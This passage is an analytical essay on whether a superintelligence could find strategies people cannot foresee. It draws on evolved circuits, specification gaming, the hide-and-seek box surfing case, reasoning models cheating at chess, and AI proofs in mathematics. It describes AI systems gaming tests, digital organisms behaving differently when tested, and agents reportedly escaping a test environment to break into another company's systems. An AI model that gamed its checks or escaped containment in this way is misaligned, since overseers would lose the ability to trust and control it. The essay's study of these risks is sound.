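He ranks domains by richness, from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, through chess and Go, to the human brain, the internet and the real world. He ranks tic-tac-toe played by two people in a room above Go as a purely logical game. Go has vastly more positions, but its logical version only lets a player place a stone or pass, while someone playing tic-tac-toe in a room can also kick over the table.

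### A chess game in a room

To win a real game of chess, you could look for good moves, but you could also bribe or drug the opponent, switch pieces while nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Yudkowsky's list of such options ends with an AI that makes its own circuits act as a radio, gets onto a nearby wireless network, and builds a smarter agent there.

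He concludes that almost every real problem is in a rich domain, or might be, because physical things affect so many other physical things. He proposes a more definite rule: if a superintelligence can do anything more complicated than report which mathematical statements have proofs, we should assume at least a one-in-three chance that it has options we can't foresee. He bases the figure on how cautious he thinks people should be, not on data.

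An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all of its options in our minds. An agent can be uncontainable in one domain but not another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a strong chess program playing a novice, who can't imagine everything it might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

In the strong form, we wouldn't recognise the agent's solution even if we saw it, just as an eleventh-century homeowner wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a page from a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI, adds that if we don't know all the rules of a domain, we can't easily set a low limit on how well an agent might do in it.

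### Predicting the result without the moves

Vernor Vinge tried to write a science fiction story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't describe exactly what a much cleverer character would do without being that clever.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states more generally that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict a more intelligent one's exact moves. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play chess as well as it did by making those moves yourself.

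A reader of that page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. This is true given enough time, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person examining one a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle therefore assumes limited time, and the objection leaves open whether Deep Blue was more intelligent than a person or only faster.

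You can sometimes predict who will win a game without being able to predict the moves. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5 per cent chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your percentages. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move that looks bad is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you should suspect that you have misjudged the move.

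As a program gets stronger, people can become surer that it will win even as they find its next move harder to predict. People therefore don't need to know exactly how a superintelligence would defeat us before they worry about one. A novice can't explain how Deep Blue will win, but knows that chess games can be won and that Deep Blue has won many of them. Nobody has comparable evidence about a contest between a superintelligence and humanity.

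### What unforeseen options do not prove

Nobody can list every possible design for a perpetual motion machine, yet physicists are confident that none would work. Similarly, being unable to list an AI's strategies does not show that one of them would succeed. For an AI to defeat us, a decisive strategy has to exist, the AI has to be able to find it, and it has to work before people respond.

Arbital concedes that an advanced agent might do no better than a human if a problem has one very good solution that no feasible search could find and all the other solutions are equally poor. Unforeseen options help only if more searching leads to better results.

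In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the difference between predicting moves and predicting results. They tell a detailed story of an AI takeover but present it as an illustration, since they don't claim to know which method an AI would use. Soares made a similar distinction in an interview on the podcast *The Great Simplification*, using the example of the physicist Leo Szilard. In the 1930s, Szilard saw that a nuclear chain reaction could lead to ruin, but he could not have predicted that the first bomb would come in 1945. The example better illustrates uncertainty about dates than about methods, because Szilard had a particular mechanism in mind.

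Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025, objected that its argument depends on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, an assumption the book hardly defends. If progress is gradual, people can learn from weaker systems before they face a stronger one. Max Harms, a researcher at the institute Soares leads, replied that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump, because even gradual progress leads to a first system capable of winning, and lessons from systems that couldn't win might not apply to it. The repairs to KataGo give his reply some support, since each defence covered little beyond the attacks the program had trained on. But people who studied those attacks did learn to recognise the whole family, as Collier's objection would suggest.

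Neither of them settles whether a decisive strategy exists. The best argument that one probably does starts from history. Tenth-century scholars would have set the limits of twentieth-century technology far too low, even though people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. We have no special reason to think we are the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

The large number of options strengthens this argument. Suppose a problem has three million untried approaches, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^3,000,000, or about 95 per cent, so you could be fairly sure that a solution existed without knowing what it was.

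The approaches may not be independent, because one obstacle might block them all. If there is an even chance of such an obstacle, the 95 per cent falls to about 48 per cent, and no number of extra approaches can raise it above 50. Conservation of energy, for example, rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine. The comparison between centuries also leaves out failures. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, and we now know that no ordinary chemical reaction can do it, however intelligent the chemist.

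Even that limit depends on the word "chemical", since physicists can make tiny amounts of gold through nuclear reactions. A proof that something is impossible covers only the mechanisms it considers. For the same reason, unplugging a computer's network cable blocks many strategies at once, but only if signals have no other way in or out.

### A circuit that used unconnected parts

Computer programs have been finding omissions like these for decades. Many were evolutionary algorithms, like the one that found the Q*bert bug. These algorithms work by keeping whatever raises the score, without any understanding of the task.

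Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used this method on a chip with internal connections that software could rearrange. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson provided none, and many people thought the task would be impossible. The circuit had only 100 small cells, and a signal passed through each in less than five billionths of a second. One cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, more than 200,000 times as long.

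Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that set up the cells. The computer tried 50 designs per generation on the real chip and scored them by how much their average output voltage differed between the two tones. No design in the first generation could do the task. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did it perfectly. The experiment took two to three weeks.

Thompson then fixed cells at constant values one at a time to see which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100. Some of these had no signal path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit work worse. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire disturbs another nearby.

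Engineers normally prevent such effects because predicting exactly how a circuit like this would behave requires solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it at once. They divide circuits into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and use transistors as switches that are either on or off. These restrictions make circuits understandable but exclude many designs that would work. Thompson's program could test a design without first predicting how it would behave, so it could search among the excluded ones.

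The circuit partly survived changes in conditions. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during evolution, but its output flickered when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another design from the final generation came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Later accounts often overstate the circuit's fragility.

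### An accidental radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar experiment with ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise, to give evolution somewhere to start. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

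Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. The scoring equipment sampled each output for only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signal was steady enough in that time to earn a good score. The circuits used the circuit board's metal tracks, connected to an open switch, as an aerial.

This is a favourite story in discussions of superintelligence, and some versions embellish it. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* says the circuit settled on a reliable sine wave almost indistinguishable from the output of an ordinary oscillator. In the original account, the radio circuits gave a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They exploited a flaw in the scoring and would have been useless as oscillators. They are still relevant to containment, because nobody had given them an aerial or any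 information about the other computers.

Several of the circuits relied on their surroundings in ways nobody had planned. In earlier experiments, some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them. One genuine oscillator stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. It worked again after the researchers reloaded it, but only if they set its switches in the original order. In the successful oscillators, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent.

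Bird and Layzell argue that an ordinary computer simulation could not have produced the radio. A programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the world to simulate, and nobody would have thought to include radio waves from the computer across the room. A program inside a simulation can exploit only what the programmers put there, including their mistakes.

### Loopholes in simulations

Such mistakes have been common. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of evolutionary algorithms surprising the people who ran them. Many are cases of specification gaming, in which the algorithm meets the literal terms of a task in a way its designer did not intend.

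| What earned a high score | What evolved | Why it worked | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving quickly over the ground | Tall, stiff creatures that fell over | Falling from a height is fast | Letting each creature settle before scoring began |
| Output in sorted order | A program that always returned an empty list | The tests did not count an empty list as out of order | Changing the tests or banning the behaviour |
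| Braking a landing aircraft gently | Controls that applied enormous force | The number grew too large to store, and the simulator sometimes read it as zero | A real aircraft would feel the full force |
| Winning at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | A move placed absurdly far away | Opposing programs enlarged their boards, ran out of memory and crashed | It needed opponents that stored the board in this way |

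The five-in-a-row program resembles the player who kicks over the table, but without any awareness of doing so. The way its network represented moves let it request extremely distant ones, and evolution kept this behavior because it won games.

Most of these tricks ended when someone noticed and changed the rules, but one took several attempts to stop. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population eventually began to rise anyway, because the organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when given the inputs used in the test.

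Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. One that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still copy itself faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by monitoring copying rates in the main population. This case matters for AI because developers also rely on tests before release. A system can behave well in a test and differently elsewhere without intending to deceive anyone, as long as the selection process rewards the difference.

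Other cases involve no error in the software. One team evolved ways for a simulated six-legged robot to walk with each foot touching the ground for a chosen fraction of the time, so that a damaged robot would have many gaits to choose from. The team assumed that the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot's gripper while it was closed, and the program found a way to hit a box so that the box forced the gripper open and ended up in its grasp. These solutions surprised experts, but anyone who watches the video can understand them, so they are grade-two strategies.

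In the collection's stories, the people who wrote the rules often failed to foresee what those rules allowed. The stories can't show how common such surprises are, because the organisers chose the best ones from 90 submissions.

### Hide-and-seek

The evolved designs mostly faced a fixed test. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when opponents improve too. They trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if they were all hidden and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers scored the opposite. Players could grab objects or lock them in place, but they earned no points for using them. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The hiders had the first 40 per cent of each game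 to prepare.

At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock the boxes in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to jump in. Only 10 million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

The researchers expected the race to end there, because the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to take a box to the locked ramps, climb onto it from a ramp, and ride it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing. A quirk in the simulation let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and any box they held moved with them. A seeker could therefore stand on a box, hold it and slide across the floor.

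The hiders responded by locking every box before building. This was close to a general solution because it removed all the seekers' movable tools, whichever one they would have used. But teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything, so the hiders' average score kept falling even after they learned the defence.

In this arms race, one side used a feature that the designers had overlooked, and the other side found a counter to it. Baker and colleagues thought that the environment probably contained no further stages, and fewer stages appeared when they made the starting positions less varied. Box surfing would fail in a real room, where a person standing on a box can't drag it along without pushing on something else. Practice at hide-and-seek gave the players a modest advantage on only three of five other tasks in the same simulated world.

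### Reasoning models that go around the task

Newer AI systems can read about a task and reason about it in words, so they can look for loopholes without first playing millions of practice games. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess engine and let them issue commands to the computer running the game. They counted how often a model tried to win by means other than playing better chess.

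In results published in February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview tried this in 37 per cent of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent, though nobody had suggested it. Both were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Two older kinds of model, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The test resembles Yudkowsky's chess game in a room, with a computer in place of the room.

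More recent models still do this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found specification gaming in models from all the leading AI companies. Training models to reason by rewarding successful results increased it substantially, and so did letting them reason for longer. Standard precautions taken while a model is in use reduced it but did not eliminate it. However, in most test environments at least one model rarely cheated, so capability doesn't make cheating unavoidable.

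The link with longer reasoning fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a more thorough search finds more ways around the rules. But the models might also have cheated because training had directly rewarded it. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart because they had no access to the companies' training environments.

The consequences now extend beyond simulations. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had left their test environment the previous month and broken into another company's systems.

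### Unwritten rules and unknown laws

A designer can overlook something by writing the rules badly, as when a test accepts an empty list as sorted, or because nobody knows that it exists, as nobody in the eleventh century knew how to move heat by compressing a gas. Careful people can search for errors in the rules in advance, and can often correct them after seeing the rules fail once, but they can't search for the consequences of a law of nature they don't know about.

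Almost all the evidence from AI concerns badly written rules or faulty simulations. When box surfing appeared, the researchers could explain it from their own code. None of these experiments revealed a physical law new to physicists, so they don't show an AI finding a solution we couldn't explain, as people in the eleventh century couldn't have explained an air conditioner.

The evolved circuits come closest. Electromagnetic coupling was well known long before Thompson's experiment, but he could not say exactly how the unconnected cells affected the rest of the circuit. Layzell's successful oscillators were just as puzzling, because simulated versions failed to oscillate even with all the expected stray electrical effects included. In both cases, an algorithm with no understanding used a regularity of one particular device. Experts hadn't known about this regularity and couldn't fully explain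 it afterwards.

An engineer shown Thompson's 1,800 bits in advance would have had no reason to expect them to distinguish two tones. In that limited sense, the circuit is a grade-three strategy. It used known physics in a combination too complicated for anyone to calculate. But Thompson could see that the circuit worked as soon as he switched it on, and the algorithm had found it only by testing about 250,000 designs on the real chip. An AI that wanted to use a similar regularity in the outside world would also have to discover it, and its experiments there might be slow, expensive or easy for people to notice.

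## Whether AI discoveries in mathematics and science are new in kind

Thompson's program found its circuit by trial and error, without reasoning about electronics. An AI system that works on mathematics has to give reasons, and in 2026 such systems began to solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Their proofs are the best evidence so far on whether an AI can find ideas that people would not, but we need to define "new" before we can judge them.

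### Surprising but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define novelty from the point of view of an observer. They call a system open-ended if the observer finds its output both novel and learnable. The observer studies what the system produces, one item after another, and tries to predict what will come later. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting item T after studying the first t items, and let E stand for an average over chance. The output is novel if something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

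for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if studying more items always improves the prediction:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Suppose a student has read ten of a system's proofs and expects an error of 0.5 in predicting the 20th and 0.8 in predicting the 40th, so the later proofs are more novel to her. She is learning if her expected error on the 20th falls to 0.3 after she has read fifteen.

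Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definition with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find every design new but can't learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs new and can learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft understands all the designs, and none surprise it. The system is therefore open-ended only for the student.

The definition fits the three grades of strategy fairly well. Grade-one strategies, which make better use of known methods, seldom surprise an expert. Grade-two strategies surprise people, who then learn them. The definition also separates the two cases within grade three, because lessons in physics would improve the eleventh-century homeowner's predictions but never the mouse's.

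Failing to learn from a system doesn't prove that it is clever, though. A television that switches at random between unrelated kinds of noise is always surprising because viewers can't learn to predict it. A mouse might find a brilliant aircraft and a heap of scrap equally baffling until the aircraft flew.

Observers can also run out of memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia's mathematics articles in order of difficulty will learn steadily until they start to forget the early ones. The chain rule then makes less sense, because they no longer remember what a derivative is. Hughes and colleagues infer that people can keep learning from human technology only because they compress knowledge into a form their collective memory can hold.

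"Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" uses AlphaGo as an example of an open-ended system, but says people could learn from it largely because people had invented Go. Nobody has measured how well mathematicians can predict AI proofs as they read more of them. We can still ask whether a proof surprised the experts, and whether they could do more mathematics after studying it.

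### Searching with a scoring program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for mathematical objects much as Thompson searched for circuits. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program, and writes an evaluator, a program that scores proposed solutions. A language model then writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the better ones join the population, where the model can alter them in turn (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*).

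Thompson's program changed its designs at random. Random changes to a computer program nearly always break it, but AlphaEvolve uses a language model trained on a great deal of human code, which can propose changes that make sense. It therefore searches much more efficiently, though it probably also favours the kinds of changes human programmers would make.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve also raised the record for the kissing number in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. Mathematicians had not found these solutions, but any of them could check one with a computer in moments.

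AlphaEvolve mostly equalled what people had already done. Google DeepMind reported that on more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Georgiev and colleagues then tried it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, including bounds for a version of the Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction.

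When a program only matches the best known solution, the result is hard to interpret. If that solution is the best possible, nothing could have beaten it. If a better one exists, the program may have got stuck at the same point people did.

People also had to do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which hidden constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The evaluator encodes what the user already knows about the problem, and a carelessly written one can leave loopholes like the one that let falling over count as running.

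### Problems with answers and problems without

Language models have since learned to write proofs in addition to programs. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks their progress with FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems whose writers already know the answers. The hardest problems, Tier 4, are meant to resemble research. When Epoch released them in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. *FrontierMath v2* (Digital Applied, 2026) describes a later audit that found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4, or 42 of the 43 problems.

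The same model did far worse on problems that nobody had solved. Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues them, chose 68 open conjectures that he thought were difficult and important. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how five models attempted each one, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their answers in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra's total rose to 5, at a cost of over $220,000.

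The requirement to use Lean makes this test harder than ordinary mathematics. Human mathematicians can cite a known theorem in one line, but a Lean proof has to include a proof of that theorem unless someone has already added it to the library. One AI proof was 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

The low score was also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI earlier that month. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI had warned of possible errors in the rest. OpenAI has not said how many attempts failed, so we can't calculate a success rate from the release.

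These counts show that AI systems can solve problems that people could not. To learn whether the systems used unfamiliar ideas, we have to examine the proofs.

### A counterexample that few people were looking for

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A fine square grid gives many such pairs. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, each point away from the edges has 12 others at distance 1. Four lie straight along the grid, and the other eight lie diagonally, because (3/5)² + (4/5)² = 1. With a spacing of 1/65 there are 36. But a finer grid also needs many more points, so the number of points at distance 1 from each point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

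In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements of points that disprove the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) gives a shortened version of the proof that mathematicians checked, along with their reflections on it.

If we treat points in the plane as complex numbers, two points are one unit apart when their difference has magnitude 1, so every number of magnitude 1 gives a direction in which to step from one point to another. The model looked for such numbers in number fields, which are systems made by adding the solutions of an equation, such as √2, to the ordinary fractions. A larger field can supply many more of these steps without their denominators growing too large. But larger fields usually have a larger root discriminant, which measures roughly how thinly the field's whole numbers are spread, and this reduces the number of unit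 distances.

The decisive step was to use a Golod–Shafarevich tower, an infinite sequence of increasingly large fields whose root discriminants stay below a fixed limit. Larger fields then keep giving a gain without the usual loss, so the number of unit distances grows faster than Erdős's bound.

Number theorists had known about these towers since the 1960s, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* notes that building them was not new. The idea of looking for counterexamples in number fields was also "not altogether new", although making it work involved subtleties. But perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to spend years trying to refute it. The model seems to have succeeded mainly by following a known idea further than people had thought worthwhile. The disproof required geometry and advanced number theory, and few people are expert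 in both.

In this case, many experts were confident of something false even though the tools for refuting it had already been published. A strategist should find that at least as worrying as an unfamiliar idea, because people leave a position undefended when they believe nobody can attack it.

### How to make a fluid blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether an incompressible fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so. The alternative is a blow-up, in which the speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that a proof of blow-up may include an outside force pushing the fluid.

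On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced that an internal system had produced such a proof. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the project. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his weblog, the agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started and exchanged 2.7 million messages along the way. If all 10,000 ran throughout, they did about 100 years of continuous work in total.

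It is easy to make a fluid blow up if the outside force can be anything. You write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equations, and call whatever is left over the force. But the leftover normally becomes infinite too, and the prize requires a smooth force, so the problem is to design a flow that blows up while its leftover stays smooth.

The mathematicians Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren rewrote OpenAI's argument so that people could follow it. Their paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), constructs a swirling flow that collapses towards a point. Whenever the time left before the blow-up shrinks by a factor of 100, the guaranteed top speed rises slightly more than tenfold. One part of the leftover fades away harmlessly. The other is a stress, a transfer of momentum between neighbouring layers of fluid, that becomes infinite in a ring-shaped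 region around the axis.

In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren (2026) cancel this stress by adding rapid oscillations, which they call pulses. The equations multiply velocity by itself. A pulse's velocity, a cos φ, averages zero over a cycle, but its square averages a²/2. A pulse can therefore carry momentum steadily in one direction while adding no flow on average. With suitable pulses, this momentum transport cancels the stress.

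The pulses must behave as real disturbances in the collapsing flow would, which restricts their shape. The layers of fluid sliding past each other first make a pulse grow, and then viscosity damps it. This limits the directions in which a pulse can carry momentum. The amount it carries is proportional to the square of its amplitude and so can't be negative, which means two families of pulses can cancel only stresses that lie in a wedge between two directions. Much of Part I is about shaping the collapsing flow so that its stress falls inside this wedge.

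Smaller errors remain, and they may point outside the wedge. To remove them, the proof keeps the main pulses and adds weak ones of the same form. If a main pulse has amplitude a and the addition has amplitude b, the momentum they carry together is proportional to

(a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b²

The middle term is negative when b is negative, so the weak pulses can correct an error in any direction. With a = 1 and b = −0.01, the total falls from 1 to 0.9801, which is the intended reduction of 0.02 plus an error of 0.0001 for the next round to remove. After enough rounds, the remaining error is smooth right up to the blow-up and can serve as the outside force.

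Lei and Ren connect most of these ingredients to earlier work. Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi had used oscillations to produce a chosen average stress, a technique central to convex integration. Others had studied how short waves grow in flows like this one, and a condition from that literature reappears in the proof. The proof is unusual because its two halves constrain each other. The collapsing flow determines which pulses are possible, and the pulses determine which collapsing flows will work, whereas earlier constructions left mathematicians much more freedom to choose the oscillations. Lei and Ren call the result "a major advance", which I think is compatible with its having familiar parts.

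Mathematicians soon built on the proof. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, worked out the limits of its method. The flow in OpenAI's construction is perfectly symmetrical in a small core around the axis. If the outside force were zero or analytic (meaning that its values in any small region fix its values everywhere), this symmetry would have to extend to the whole flow near the blow-up point, and a symmetrical flow of this type can't blow up. Any blow-up without a force would therefore need a different construction. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, used OpenAI's solution to build a blow-up close to any given smooth flow.

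By the standard of Hughes and colleagues, the proof was surprising and learnable, so it belongs in grade two. Specialists understood enough of it within weeks to simplify it, extend it and find its limits.

### How far mathematicians have checked the claims

The Navier–Stokes proof came with a Lean version, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said gives mathematicians confidence that the result is correct. But Lean checks only the statement and proof entered into it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Constantin and colleagues say they have not verified the construction.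 The Clay institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review.

It is also unclear how independent the discovery was. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had fallen, and knowing that a problem can be solved is useful. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released AI-assisted results on related equations. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's system had drawn on drafts the pair kept in an OpenAI coding tool. OpenAI denied it and said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence, including through training. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blow-up with no outside force, but they have not yet released a data file that others need to check the claim.

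### Familiar methods carried very far

Another of OpenAI's results is even stronger evidence for recombination. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and one of the Clay problems is, in part, to prove that the theory makes mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted OpenAI's proof of that part in November 2026. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

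Ten mathematicians like Balaban would be a small collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, or the equivalent of one Balaban working ten times as fast. According to Witten, people lacked labour of very high quality, which the AI supplied. He expects the other half of the problem to take much longer, because he knows of no earlier work that an AI could build on in the same way. If an AI solved that half soon, the solution would be better evidence of unfamiliar ideas than anything in the first half.

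The proofs that experts have explained so far mostly combine known techniques, but they may not be typical, because experts begin with the proofs they can follow. Schut and colleagues' study of AlphaZero had a similar bias, since it discarded any concept that another program couldn't learn. Mathematicians complain that many recent AI papers are almost impenetrable, so some could contain a new kind of idea without our knowing it yet.

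Calling a discovery recombination can also understate how new it is. Human mathematicians mostly work by combining earlier ideas, and so did the hunters who put a European rudder on a kayak. A field with 1,000 techniques would have about 500,000 possible pairs and 166 million possible triples. Most would be useless, but no person would know all 1,000 techniques well enough to tell which are useful. An AI that did could keep surprising us for a long time without inventing a new technique.

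### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved it. He released 17 million lines of Lean code, but not the more than 250,000 pages of writing that he said the work had also produced. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

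Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits he is not yet expert in those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended the release, and wrote that having a proof and understanding it are now clearly different things.

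This is as close as mathematics has come to a grade-three discovery. Reading 250,000 pages at 20 pages a day would take 34 years, and by the end the reader would have forgotten the beginning. Without Lean, an expert given the whole argument would have had little chance of recognising that it worked.

Yet the proof's length may be due more to how Claude wrote it than to how hard its ideas are. Alpöge says that the code is full of rubbish and expects most of the argument to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. OpenAI's blow-up became much easier to follow after two people rewrote it. A few days of confusion are no evidence that the ideas in the Riemann proof exceed human capacity, but we would have some reason to think so if years of similar effort failed to produce an explanation that a number theorist could learn.

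### Weaker evidence from science

There is less evidence outside mathematics. According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may have contributed something useful, but we can't tell from this case whether an AI would have found the system without the group.

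In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by using research questions from papers not yet published. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two such projects, but the original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. A run of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two projects are too few to support a general conclusion, and authors may judge rivals to their own work harshly. Still, in these tests the agents could carry out a study but did not meet the standards of experts in the subject.

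### Whether success depends on automatic checks

One reason to doubt that these results bear on strategy is that war and business, as Byrnes noted, have no automatic check like AlphaEvolve's evaluators or Lean, which checked the proofs. Such a check makes even a low success rate valuable. If a system proposes 100 plans and 3 of them would work, a reliable automatic test lets you find the 3. Otherwise you have to pick a plan without testing it, and you will probably pick a bad one.

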